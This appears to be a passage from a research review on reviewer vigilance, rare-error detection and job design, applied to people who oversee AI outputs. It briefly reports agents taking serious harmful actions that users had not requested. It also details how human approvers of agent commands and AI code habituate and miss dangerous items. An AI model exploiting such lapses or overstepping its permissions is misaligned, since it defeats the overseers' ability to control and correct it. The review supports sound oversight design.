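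Participants watched photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key for city scenes, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, pressing for one particular mountain would cost the whole $18, and other mistakes cost nothing. Participants were told that this mountain, marked with a green outline, would appear at random, but it always appeared after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed.

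Four groups of 17 or 18 people each did two sessions. The figures are the change in d′ per minute:

| First session | Second session |
|---|---|
| Small losses: −0.08 | One large loss: −0.01 |
| One large loss: −0.11 | Small losses: −0.07 |
| No reward: −0.11 | One large loss: 0.00 |
| One large loss: −0.03 | One large loss: +0.02 |

Only declines of 0.07 or more were statistically distinguishable from zero. A decline of 0.08 a minute adds up to a substantial 0.8 over ten minutes. None of the three groups that faced the large loss in their second session declined. Of the two that faced it first, one declined, so practice seems to matter. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task may still drain resources, and that a constant stake works best once the task is familiar.

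This is good evidence that depletion isn't the whole explanation, at least over ten minutes. The two versions differed in whether a participant still had as much to lose in the ninth minute as in the first. The maximum loss was $18 in both, so the result doesn't show that higher pay keeps raters attentive.

A longer session gave a similar result. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 20 people identified the middle letter in rows of Ms and Ns for 2 hours and 20 minutes without a rest. Without rewards, accuracy fell from 93% in the first 20 minutes to 88% between 80 and 100 minutes. The researchers then offered money for correct answers, and accuracy rose to 94%. The same offer early in the session had made no significant difference.

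These participants were evidently still able to do the task well after an hour and a half. Their recovery was incomplete, though, because in brain recordings the electrical response to each row returned to its early size but still came later than at the start. A message on the screen announced the paid block, and no comparison group saw a message without an offer of money, so some of the improvement may have come from the interruption.

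Interest seems to work in the same direction. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise two studies, by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, in which greater motivation and interest went with smaller increases in mind wandering and media multitasking, and smaller declines in performance. Depletion alone would not predict this. Still, laboratory vigilance tasks are so dull that almost any change could make them more interesting, and a cardiologist reviewing unusual cases may benefit much less from such changes.

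### From signals to text

A rater's work differs from all these tasks in at least two ways. Each item is new, which may hold her attention better than watching a pointer does. Each item also takes minutes to read, so she can read the first paragraph attentively and miss an error in the sixth. An experiment that scores one keypress per item can't measure this kind of lapse within an item.

Tasks with symbols are somewhat closer to rating, and their results vary widely. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley analysed data from 180 people who played cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal activity, which averaged 490, or malicious activity, which averaged 510. One set in five was malicious. Over 12 minutes, hits and false alarms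 each fell by about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of any decline.

The researchers' model separated attentive responses from lapses. Lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials, and during lapses people became less likely to guess "malicious". Their estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, perhaps through practice, which partly offset the lapses. The criterion didn't change, and Gyles and colleagues suggest this was because the instructions gave people a number, 500, to compare with. A rubric with explicit thresholds might also keep raters' criteria stable, though the study didn't test this.

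There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The task lasted only twelve minutes, and malicious sets were common. Gyles and colleagues cite an experiment by Victoria Claypoole and colleagues that used pairs of digits. At most 2% of items were targets, and hits fell by about 35 points between the first six minutes and the next six. The analysis of the twelve-minute task also left out 20 of the original 200 participants because they scored close to chance in at least one of the three four-minute blocks. That rule removes people who misunderstood the task, but it would also remove anyone who began well and then stopped trying.

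*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record for text. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled more than 3,500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, mostly in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, measured with a form of kappa on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. The sharpest drop, from 82 to 64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement for the whole dataset was 76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention but doesn't show how weak the final batches were.

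Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students began labelling on autopilot, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The three students' average runs of identical labels lengthened from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling the final positive, negative and neutral labels at random would already give an average run of about 1.6. A modest rise in the share of neutral tweets could produce 1.9 without any loss of attention. The researchers also counted more runs of five or more in the later batches, but a change in the mix of tweets would increase those too.

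Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical gap between labels shrank from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that change came before agreement fell, and the students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread them over more days.

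The researchers think that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. Another possibility is that the students sometimes worked side by side and talked. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them from talking, and agreement of 98 is remarkably high when the researchers call the line between negative and neutral tweets ambiguous. If the students talked mostly during the early batches, the starting figure was too high and part of the decline isn't real.

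Even if the whole decline is real, it took place over about ten weeks, so it is weak evidence for how long one session should last. It is also a decline in agreement, which isn't the same as accuracy. Beck's labellers grew more lenient, which is closer to a session effect, but that doesn't show they became less accurate either.

### Breaks and changes of task

Breaks helped in most experiments that tested them. In 1958, Herbert Jenkins had people watch for double steps on a version of Mackworth's clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the light as time passed. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both declines. The same year, P. D. McCormack interrupted people after 40 minutes of a similar task. They responded faster afterwards, and a longer interruption improved their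 speed more. Klein and Feltmate describe both studies.

A break may help even if it gives people little rest. In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras argued that people lose hold of a goal they have pursued for too long, and that brief, infrequent breaks help because people drop the goal and take it up again. That would explain why Mackworth's telephone call worked. Esterman and colleagues note that there is also evidence that breaks don't help.

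It is less clear whether a change of task can replace a break. According to Ariga and Lleras's account, it should if the new task has a different goal. But in experiments cited by Gyles and colleagues, Eric Greenlee and colleagues changed the sense that people used to follow the display, and interpreted the results as depletion of a resource that the senses share. If they are right, a rater who moves from reading answers to listening to recordings still isn't resting. Job rotation may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these experiments don't support counting an hour on another rating task as a break.

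### Choosing a schedule

No experiment here supports a particular maximum session length for people who rate or review text. Detections declined after half an hour on Mackworth's clock and within five minutes in some fast tasks, while the cybersecurity players' detections hardly declined in twelve minutes. Limits of 30, 60 or 90 minutes are therefore conventions. It is reasonable to schedule the first pause within half an hour, because Mackworth found a reliable loss after that point. It is then reasonable to adjust the schedule if misses on comparable items start to rise earlier or later.

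The evidence on pace supports letting people set their own speed, especially when they have to judge from memory, but it doesn't support any particular number of items per hour. A manager can work out a minimum time per item from the amount of reading involved. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word prompt and two 400-word answers take four minutes to read once, before the rater has checked anything. A two-minute limit would force raters to skim.

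Breaks have the best support, although their ideal length and spacing are unknown. Jenkins's schedule adds 10% to the paid time needed for the same amount of work. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate would fall from 85% to 75% without breaks, and breaks prevent the whole decline. Late in the session, she would then catch about 77 errors (85 / 1.1) in the same paid time it would take her to catch 75 without breaks. Even in this best case, breaks only slightly increase the number of errors caught. If detection would otherwise fall from 70% to 50%, she would catch about 64 errors instead of 50, and the case for breaks is much stronger.

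A break every five minutes would probably annoy a rater who is halfway through a long answer, so pausing between items makes more sense than pausing on a fixed timer. The break should take the rater away from the queue, and any target for items per hour should exclude break time.

The evidence for having raters label shared items within the same few days is weak and comes mainly from the Setswana project. It is still an easy precaution if the schedule allows it. The raters should work separately, though, because otherwise high agreement may only mean that they talked to each other.

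## Keeping reviewers alert when most outputs are acceptable

Even a well-rested reviewer can let faulty outputs through when they are rare. If 99 outputs in 100 are fine, she expects the next one to be fine too. Experiments in which people search images for rare targets show how much this matters. The evidence on people who approve AI systems' commands, code and grades is newer and harder to interpret.

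### The prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this pattern, called the prevalence effect. Their targets are even rarer in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

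*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search in which 40–60% of images contained a target and one in which 1–30% did. At low prevalence, people were much more reluctant to report a target, with a criterion (c) 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

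The true shift is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications gave too little data.

Raising the criterion makes sense for a person who simply wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If p is the prevalence, signal detection theory gives the best criterion for that goal:

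c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Take an invented reviewer with a d′ of 3 who checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty:

| Criterion | Faulty outputs found | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best if half are faulty) | 93 | 661 | 668 |
| 1.53 (best if 1% are faulty) | 49 | 12 | 63 |

The stricter criterion cuts her mistakes by nine tenths, but she now misses half of the faulty outputs. That is an improvement only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If one miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, her best criterion goes back to 0. A manager who scores reviewers on overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare errors.

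People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, so someone reading a long answer might stop checking after the second paragraph. Inattention may matter even more, as the title of a paper by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggests: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. Mind wandering can fit the pooled results, because a person who answers "nothing there" without looking has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which partly looks like a stricter criterion.

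The size of the effect depends on whether people learn the right answers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every item, probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. In some tasks the effect disappears without feedback. Song and Wolfe found this for road hazards, and Lyu and colleagues found it for cancerous blood cells, even among experts. David Levari and colleagues found the opposite shift in a sorting task without feedback. As one category became rarer, participants began to include items in it they had previously left out.

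A rater who looks for harmful answers and never hears whether she was right could therefore become either more or less ready to flag them as they become rarer. An engineer who approves an agent's commands gets something closer to constant feedback, since most commands run without visible harm. Her situation is probably closer to the experiments that found a large effect.

Image search resembles reviewing more closely than Mackworth's clock does, because the image stays in view until the person moves on. Target frequency matters in tasks with brief signals as well as in image search. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch for images that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. People were better at telling these targets from other images when targets were more common, but raising the targets'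 share from 10% to 20% did not stop detection from falling over time.

### Attempts to counter the effect

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

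*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several later attempts that failed to reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the image in half. Filming people improved their detection in general, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Results are mixed on whether a second reader reduces the effect.

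People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues eliminated it by asking people to pick the item in each image that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. Someone still has to decide whether the chosen item is a target, and when Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision, the effect returned. Asking a reviewer to mark the most doubtful sentence in every answer might make her read to the end, but this result suggests that she could still be too reluctant to call that sentence an error.

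Becker and colleagues had more success with inserted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. In another part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students got these as a block in the middle, with a T in half of them. Others got them scattered through the session, with a T in every one. Both versions helped students find more of the real Ts without a clear rise in false alarms.

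The scattered version raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Later experiments suggested that it helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies with feedback, which fits this explanation. People learn from feedback on every item that targets are rare, but targets seem common when the feedback is on inserted ones.

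Inserted targets help only if they resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, how much the insertions helped them find each letter depended on how often the researchers had inserted it. Eye tracking showed that the inserted letters drew people's attention towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more items. A reviewer who sees many inserted arithmetic errors may get better at catching arithmetic errors but still miss invented references.

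False feedback can also help people find rare targets. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets when there were none, and people then found more real ones. In simulated breast screening, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated participants' misses so much that participants became too ready to report cancer. Lying to employees about their mistakes is a poor basis for a permanent job. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own motivation also reduces the effect, which is more promising for job design.

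### Artificial threats in airport screening

Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system of artificial targets that many countries require for airport baggage screening. The software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, she immediately gets a message that it was artificial. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take remedial training.

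It is less clear whether the system keeps screeners alert. Becker and colleagues say that agencies use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and say only that it might directly improve detection of real threats. Their letter experiments make that improvement plausible, since screeners who keep finding guns have reason to expect more. But a laboratory session in which a quarter of the displays contain a target is very different from airport screening.

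*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners on the job. This figure alone can't show whether artificial threats help, because the rate might have been as high or higher without them.

Breast screening provides a more direct comparison. The main result of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, stated in its full title, is that inserting catch trials (known cases added to the queue) "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". Double screening uses a second reader, so catch trials could still help a reader working alone. On this evidence, a clinic that already uses two readers has little reason to add catch trials.

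### One dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct experiment with AI agents appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent, asks the user for permission before running a command. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

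Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The margin of error on the overall rate is about two percentage points.

The decline during a session is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may be people who click quickly anyway. Anthropic doesn't state how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap, so readers can't judge how much of the difference is due to chance or to the kind of tester.

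The setting could have raised or lowered the overall rate. Testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful, as filming did in the search experiments. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the same article announces an automated check as the new default for many users.

A strict criterion alone would not explain such a low rate well. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If testers refused 3% of safe commands, the same share of all requests that users refuse in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8. The invented reviewer above had a d′ of 3 and still found half of the errors with a strict criterion. A d′ near 0.8 for a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous would suggest that most testers did not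 read it or did not understand it.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 deserved refusal. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits.

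Users' settings are better evidence that people find approval requests tiresome. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Some of those rules may be sensible, but a manager who adds more approval requests can't assume people will keep them switched on.

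### Habit or justified trust in code review

Reviewing a finished piece of code takes longer than approving a command, and the reviewer usually leaves a written record. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used such records to follow 400 people over about seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews. The table compares the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews by how many each person had already done:

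| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. These rates look low because some reviews contained comments without a verdict. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the late period, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. The typical time between the opening of a pull request and its review increased from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

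These reviewers may have stopped looking closely after many acceptable changes. They may also have been right to trust the agents more, since all four of the main agents received updates during the period. The reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since in the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. This suggests that the cause is specific to AI agents, but it could be either better code or declining scrutiny.

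Yu and colleagues' best argument that better code did not cause the rise in approval is that approval rose with the number of agents' pull requests a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. If updates to the agents were responsible, the date should matter more. But a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code, because people who work with an agent may learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

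The researchers put more weight on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (correlation −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly. The argument is weaker than it seems, because comments mainly record the problems a reviewer chooses to write about, and better code gives her fewer of those however carefully she reads.

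The longer wait is also inconclusive, because it includes the hours a pull request spent in a queue, and Yu and colleagues have no record of how long anyone spent reading. They interpret the pattern as pull requests waiting longer and reviewers spending less time inspecting them, which is plausible for people with a growing backlog.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect habituation, but the study can't confirm it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality. Counting the defects found after approval would help a great deal, as would inserting known errors. Even if the extra trust was justified in 2025, a reviewer who stops inspecting changes is unlikely to notice when an agent gets worse.

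### Deferring to an AI system's answer

A reviewer who notices an error may still leave it in place because she trusts the AI system more than herself. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had.

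When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an AI system. This difference of about 14% rose to 22%, or 0.30 points, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

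The teachers hardly had to search for the error, and each judged only one exercise, so the experiment measures deference and can't show what happens to attention during a long session. The grades were also quite inaccurate under both labels. The suggestion was three points too low, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague still ended up more than a point away from the fair grade. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so it is hard to know how much of that error the suggestion caused.

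Teachers' views of the grader's ability seem to explain much of their deference to harsh AI grades. But they rated that ability only after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured effort in a fact-checking experiment. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

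In the second stage, seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average time people spent per statement from 48 to 45 seconds, and the share of statements for which they clicked a search link from 42% to 37%. Yet accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The estimates were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true, so spending less time on statements with confident estimates was mostly sensible.

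In those cases, people would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Lower effort did make people's own information slightly worse, mostly for statements the AI confidently rated false, but the overall effect was very small.

These results don't transfer easily to rare errors, because about a third of the statements were false and participants saw the right answer after every judgment. A reviewer whose AI system is confidently wrong once in 1,000 outputs would save the same effort, but a single miss might cost her much more than 35 cents.

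### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer routine items. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only 17% of the time. If that rate applies elsewhere, ending every session before fatigue or habit sets in would leave most of the problem in place.

Filtering out routine requests might help more than shortening the session, because it also raises the share of dangerous ones. The early testers were still seeing mostly ordinary requests, so 17% isn't necessarily the limit. But dangerous requests could still be rare after filtering. Suppose 2 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter automatically approves 900 safe ones. The reviewer then sees 2 dangerous requests in 100. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of images, and people in those experiments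 still became much more reluctant to report them.

Inserting known errors raises the share of faulty outputs more quickly. In a queue where 1% of outputs are faulty, adding 10 known errors to every 100 outputs raises the share to 10%. Reaching the 25% used in Becker and colleagues' experiment would take 32 known errors per 100 outputs. About a quarter of the items the reviewer checks would then be ones the manager already knows are wrong. Somebody also has to keep inventing realistic errors, and the reviewer may raise more false alarms on real work.

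Anthropic's swapped text shows that a manager can safely insert a dangerous command, because nothing runs when the reviewer approves it. But Anthropic used the swap to measure people's performance and did not test whether repeated swaps improve it. Before relying on this method, it would be worth running a small trial to measure how many real or unfamiliar errors people catch, since they may only learn to recognise the inserted ones.

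Asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's might prevent the kind of deference that Goulas and colleagues found. A teacher who has already written down a grade of 8 has a reason to question the AI's suggested 5. This works best when reviewers can reach their own answer in a reasonable time. An engineer reviewing a pull request would have to write much of the code herself, though she could say what a command will do before she approves it.

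The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's estimate is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of people's judgments and the AI's estimates would be 75.3% accurate. That is hardly better than the 74.9% they got by automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest along with its estimate. But the people whose judgments they used had already seen the AI's estimate, so the calculation doesn't test the effect of judging first.

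Radiologists also struggle to combine AI predictions with their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Unless training can correct these mistakes, the paper recommends giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to both.

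Automating the check has the strongest result. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands that the testers had seen, and it blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Those figures also show what the two would have caught together:

| Check | Caught, of 100 dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5 |
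| Person, average | 14 |
| Person, early in the session | 17 |
| Automated check | 89 |
| Automated check and person together | 90 |

The person adds less than one percentage point. The table doesn't cover mistaken refusals, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in this experiment.

Data from ordinary use provide some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions, and they came from different users doing different work.

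Partial automation was also the best arrangement for fact-checking in Agarwal and colleagues' study. It automated the cases where GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. They estimate that people should handle about 46% of statements with GPT-4o but only 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access. The estimated gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These are predictions based on how people responded to the older model.

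A reviewer's alertness depends heavily on where in the process she comes in. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and an automated check blocks 89 of them along with 1% of the safe ones (the 1% is an invented figure). If she reviews the commands that passed, only about one in 900 is dangerous, and people miss the most when problems are that rare. If she reviews the blocked commands, almost half are dangerous, so she has good reason to read each one.

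The 11 dangerous commands that passed are still a problem. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which covers some of these commands. For the rest, a reviewer could examine a random sample of the passed commands, with known dangerous ones mixed in so that the commands she sees aren't almost all safe.

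## Choosing between more tasks and more responsibility

A manager who suspects that the problem is the reviewing job itself, rather than its schedule or queue, can add tasks to it (job enlargement) or give reviewers more say in decisions (job enrichment). Researchers have compared these options since the 1960s, mostly among clerks, factory workers and telephone staff. Their evidence is much stronger on whether people like their work than on whether they notice errors.

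### Herzberg's zeros

The psychologist Frederick Herzberg drew the distinction in a 1968 article, reprinted in Harvard Business Review's *Best of HBR* (2003). He drew on 12 investigations in which 1,685 employees described events that had made them extremely satisfied or dissatisfied at work. What he called motivators, such as achievement, recognition and responsibility, made up 81% of the factors behind satisfaction. "Hygiene" factors, such as company policy, supervision and salary, made up 69% of the factors behind dissatisfaction. He concluded that good hygiene factors stop people being unhappy, but only the work itself can make them want to do it well.

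Herzberg thought that most attempts to improve dull jobs merely made them bigger. If a job means nothing to the person doing it, adding another meaningless task does not make it more meaningful, and neither does rotating between meaningless tasks, such as washing dishes and then washing silverware. He also objected to removing the difficult parts of a job so that people can do more of the easy ones. A manager who sends every hard comparison to a few experts does this to the other raters, even if it improves the labels.

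In his account, enrichment gives people responsibility that their supervisor used to have. He tested it on correspondents who answered stockholders' letters for a large corporation. Over two months, one group began to sign their own letters, write in a more personal style and take questions to expert colleagues before going to their supervisor. Supervisors stopped reminding them how many letters they had to answer, and checked only one in ten of the experienced correspondents' letters instead of all of them.

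The group's results got worse at first, then improved from the third month. After six months its members were outperforming a control group, liked their jobs more and were absent less often. Herzberg set up two other groups to test whether attention from management was enough to raise performance. They did about as well as the control group.

This suggests that fewer checks don't have to mean worse work. But Herzberg doesn't report how many people took part or how the company chose the groups, and the enriched group started out below the control group, so some of its gain may have been an ordinary recovery. His performance index also combined the quality of letters with the speed of reply, so it can't show whether the correspondents made fewer mistakes.

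Herzberg's wider theory has not held up well. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, cite several researchers who failed to confirm it, and suggest that the split between motivators and hygiene factors may come largely from his research method, possibly because people take credit for good events and blame the company for bad ones. The difference between enlargement and enrichment doesn't depend on that split, though.

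### Five characteristics of a job

Hackman and Oldham wanted a theory that a manager could measure. Theirs, the job characteristics model, describes any job by five characteristics, which should produce three psychological states:

| Characteristic | The job has more of it if the worker | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | uses several different skills | The work feels meaningful |
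| Task identity | completes a whole piece of work | The work feels meaningful |
| Task significance | affects other people's lives or work | The work feels meaningful |
| Autonomy | decides when and how to do it | She feels responsible for the outcome |
| Feedback | can tell from the work itself how well she is doing | She knows her results |

People can find simple work significant. Hackman and Oldham's example is tightening nuts on aircraft brakes, which should feel more meaningful than filling boxes with paper clips even if it takes no more skill.

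When the states occur together, a person learns that she has personally done well at something she cares about. This feels good, so she tries to do well again. The cycle should weaken if any state is missing. A doctor who rates medical answers may care about them and choose her own way of checking, but if she never finds out which of her judgments were right, she has little to feel good about. Preference work is especially prone to this problem because many comparisons have no agreed answer.

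The effect should be stronger for people with high "growth need strength", a wish to learn and develop at work. Hackman and Oldham measured it by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, such as one that involves important decisions and one with pleasant colleagues. They tested the whole model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations.

The correlation between a job's overall score and the employee's motivation was 0.52 among the quarter of employees with the strongest growth needs and 0.27 among the quarter with the weakest. The correlations between job score and managers' ratings of employees' work were 0.44 and 0.20 respectively, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The correlations were positive in both groups, so there was no sign that people with weak growth needs did worse in richer jobs.

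People's sense of responsibility depended about equally on all five characteristics in the model, although it was expected to depend mainly on autonomy. That makes it harder to predict what a rater would gain if the only change were more freedom over her method.

### The motivating potential score

To sum up a job in one number, Hackman and Oldham combine the characteristics, each rated from 1 to 7:

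motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The three characteristics that make work meaningful can stand in for each other, but autonomy and feedback each multiply the whole score. Suppose a routine rating job scores 2 for variety, 2 for identity, 3 for significance, 2 for autonomy and 1 for feedback. The manager could enlarge it by adding topic tags and formatting checks, which raises variety to 4. She could tell raters how their judgments turned out, which raises only feedback. Or she could enrich the whole job by giving each rater a subject area to look after:

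| Invented job | Ratings | Motivating potential | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Enlarged | 4, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Routine with feedback | 2, 2, 3, 2, 5 | 23 | 14 |
| Enriched | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 117 | 24 |

Enlargement achieves about 1% of the gain from enrichment under the formula, and 14% under a simple sum. Enrichment comes out well ahead either way, but the formula overstates the gap, because a job that scores 117 isn't 25 times as motivating as one that scores 4.7.

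Hackman and Oldham's own data give no reason to prefer the multiplication. They compared both methods with three questionnaire measures, and the simple sum did slightly better each time:

| Correlation with | Motivating potential | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| General satisfaction | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Satisfaction with personal growth | 0.63 | 0.67 |

They call these differences negligible in practice. Multiplying can magnify errors in the ratings, which may be why it did no better.

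The comparison doesn't show whether a job with no feedback can be motivating if its other characteristics are good. The five characteristics tend to rise and fall together, so the comparison probably included few jobs with plenty of variety and almost no feedback, where the two methods' results differ most. A manager can safely use the five ratings to look for weak points, but shouldn't use the product to calculate how much a change would help.

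### Satisfaction and performance

Richer jobs are more strongly linked to satisfaction than to performance. In Hackman and Oldham's data, the motivating potential score explained about 18% of the variation in general satisfaction and 6% of the variation in manager-rated performance. Skill variety, the characteristic that enlargement mainly raises, had a correlation of 0.32 with satisfaction but only 0.07 with rated performance. Feedback and autonomy had somewhat higher correlations with performance, at 0.21 and 0.19.

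Even that measure of performance is a poor guide to accuracy. It averages managers' ratings of effort, quality and quantity, so a rater who works hard but carelessly could score well.

The main meta-analysis has a similar gap. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies of almost 220,000 people. Motivational characteristics, which include Hackman and Oldham's five, explained 34% of the variation in job satisfaction and 25% of the variation in subjective performance. The second figure is substantial, but it is based on someone's judgment rather than a count, so it doesn't show that people in richer jobs produce more or make fewer errors. Most studies of this kind also question people only once, and few change a job and then measure the result.

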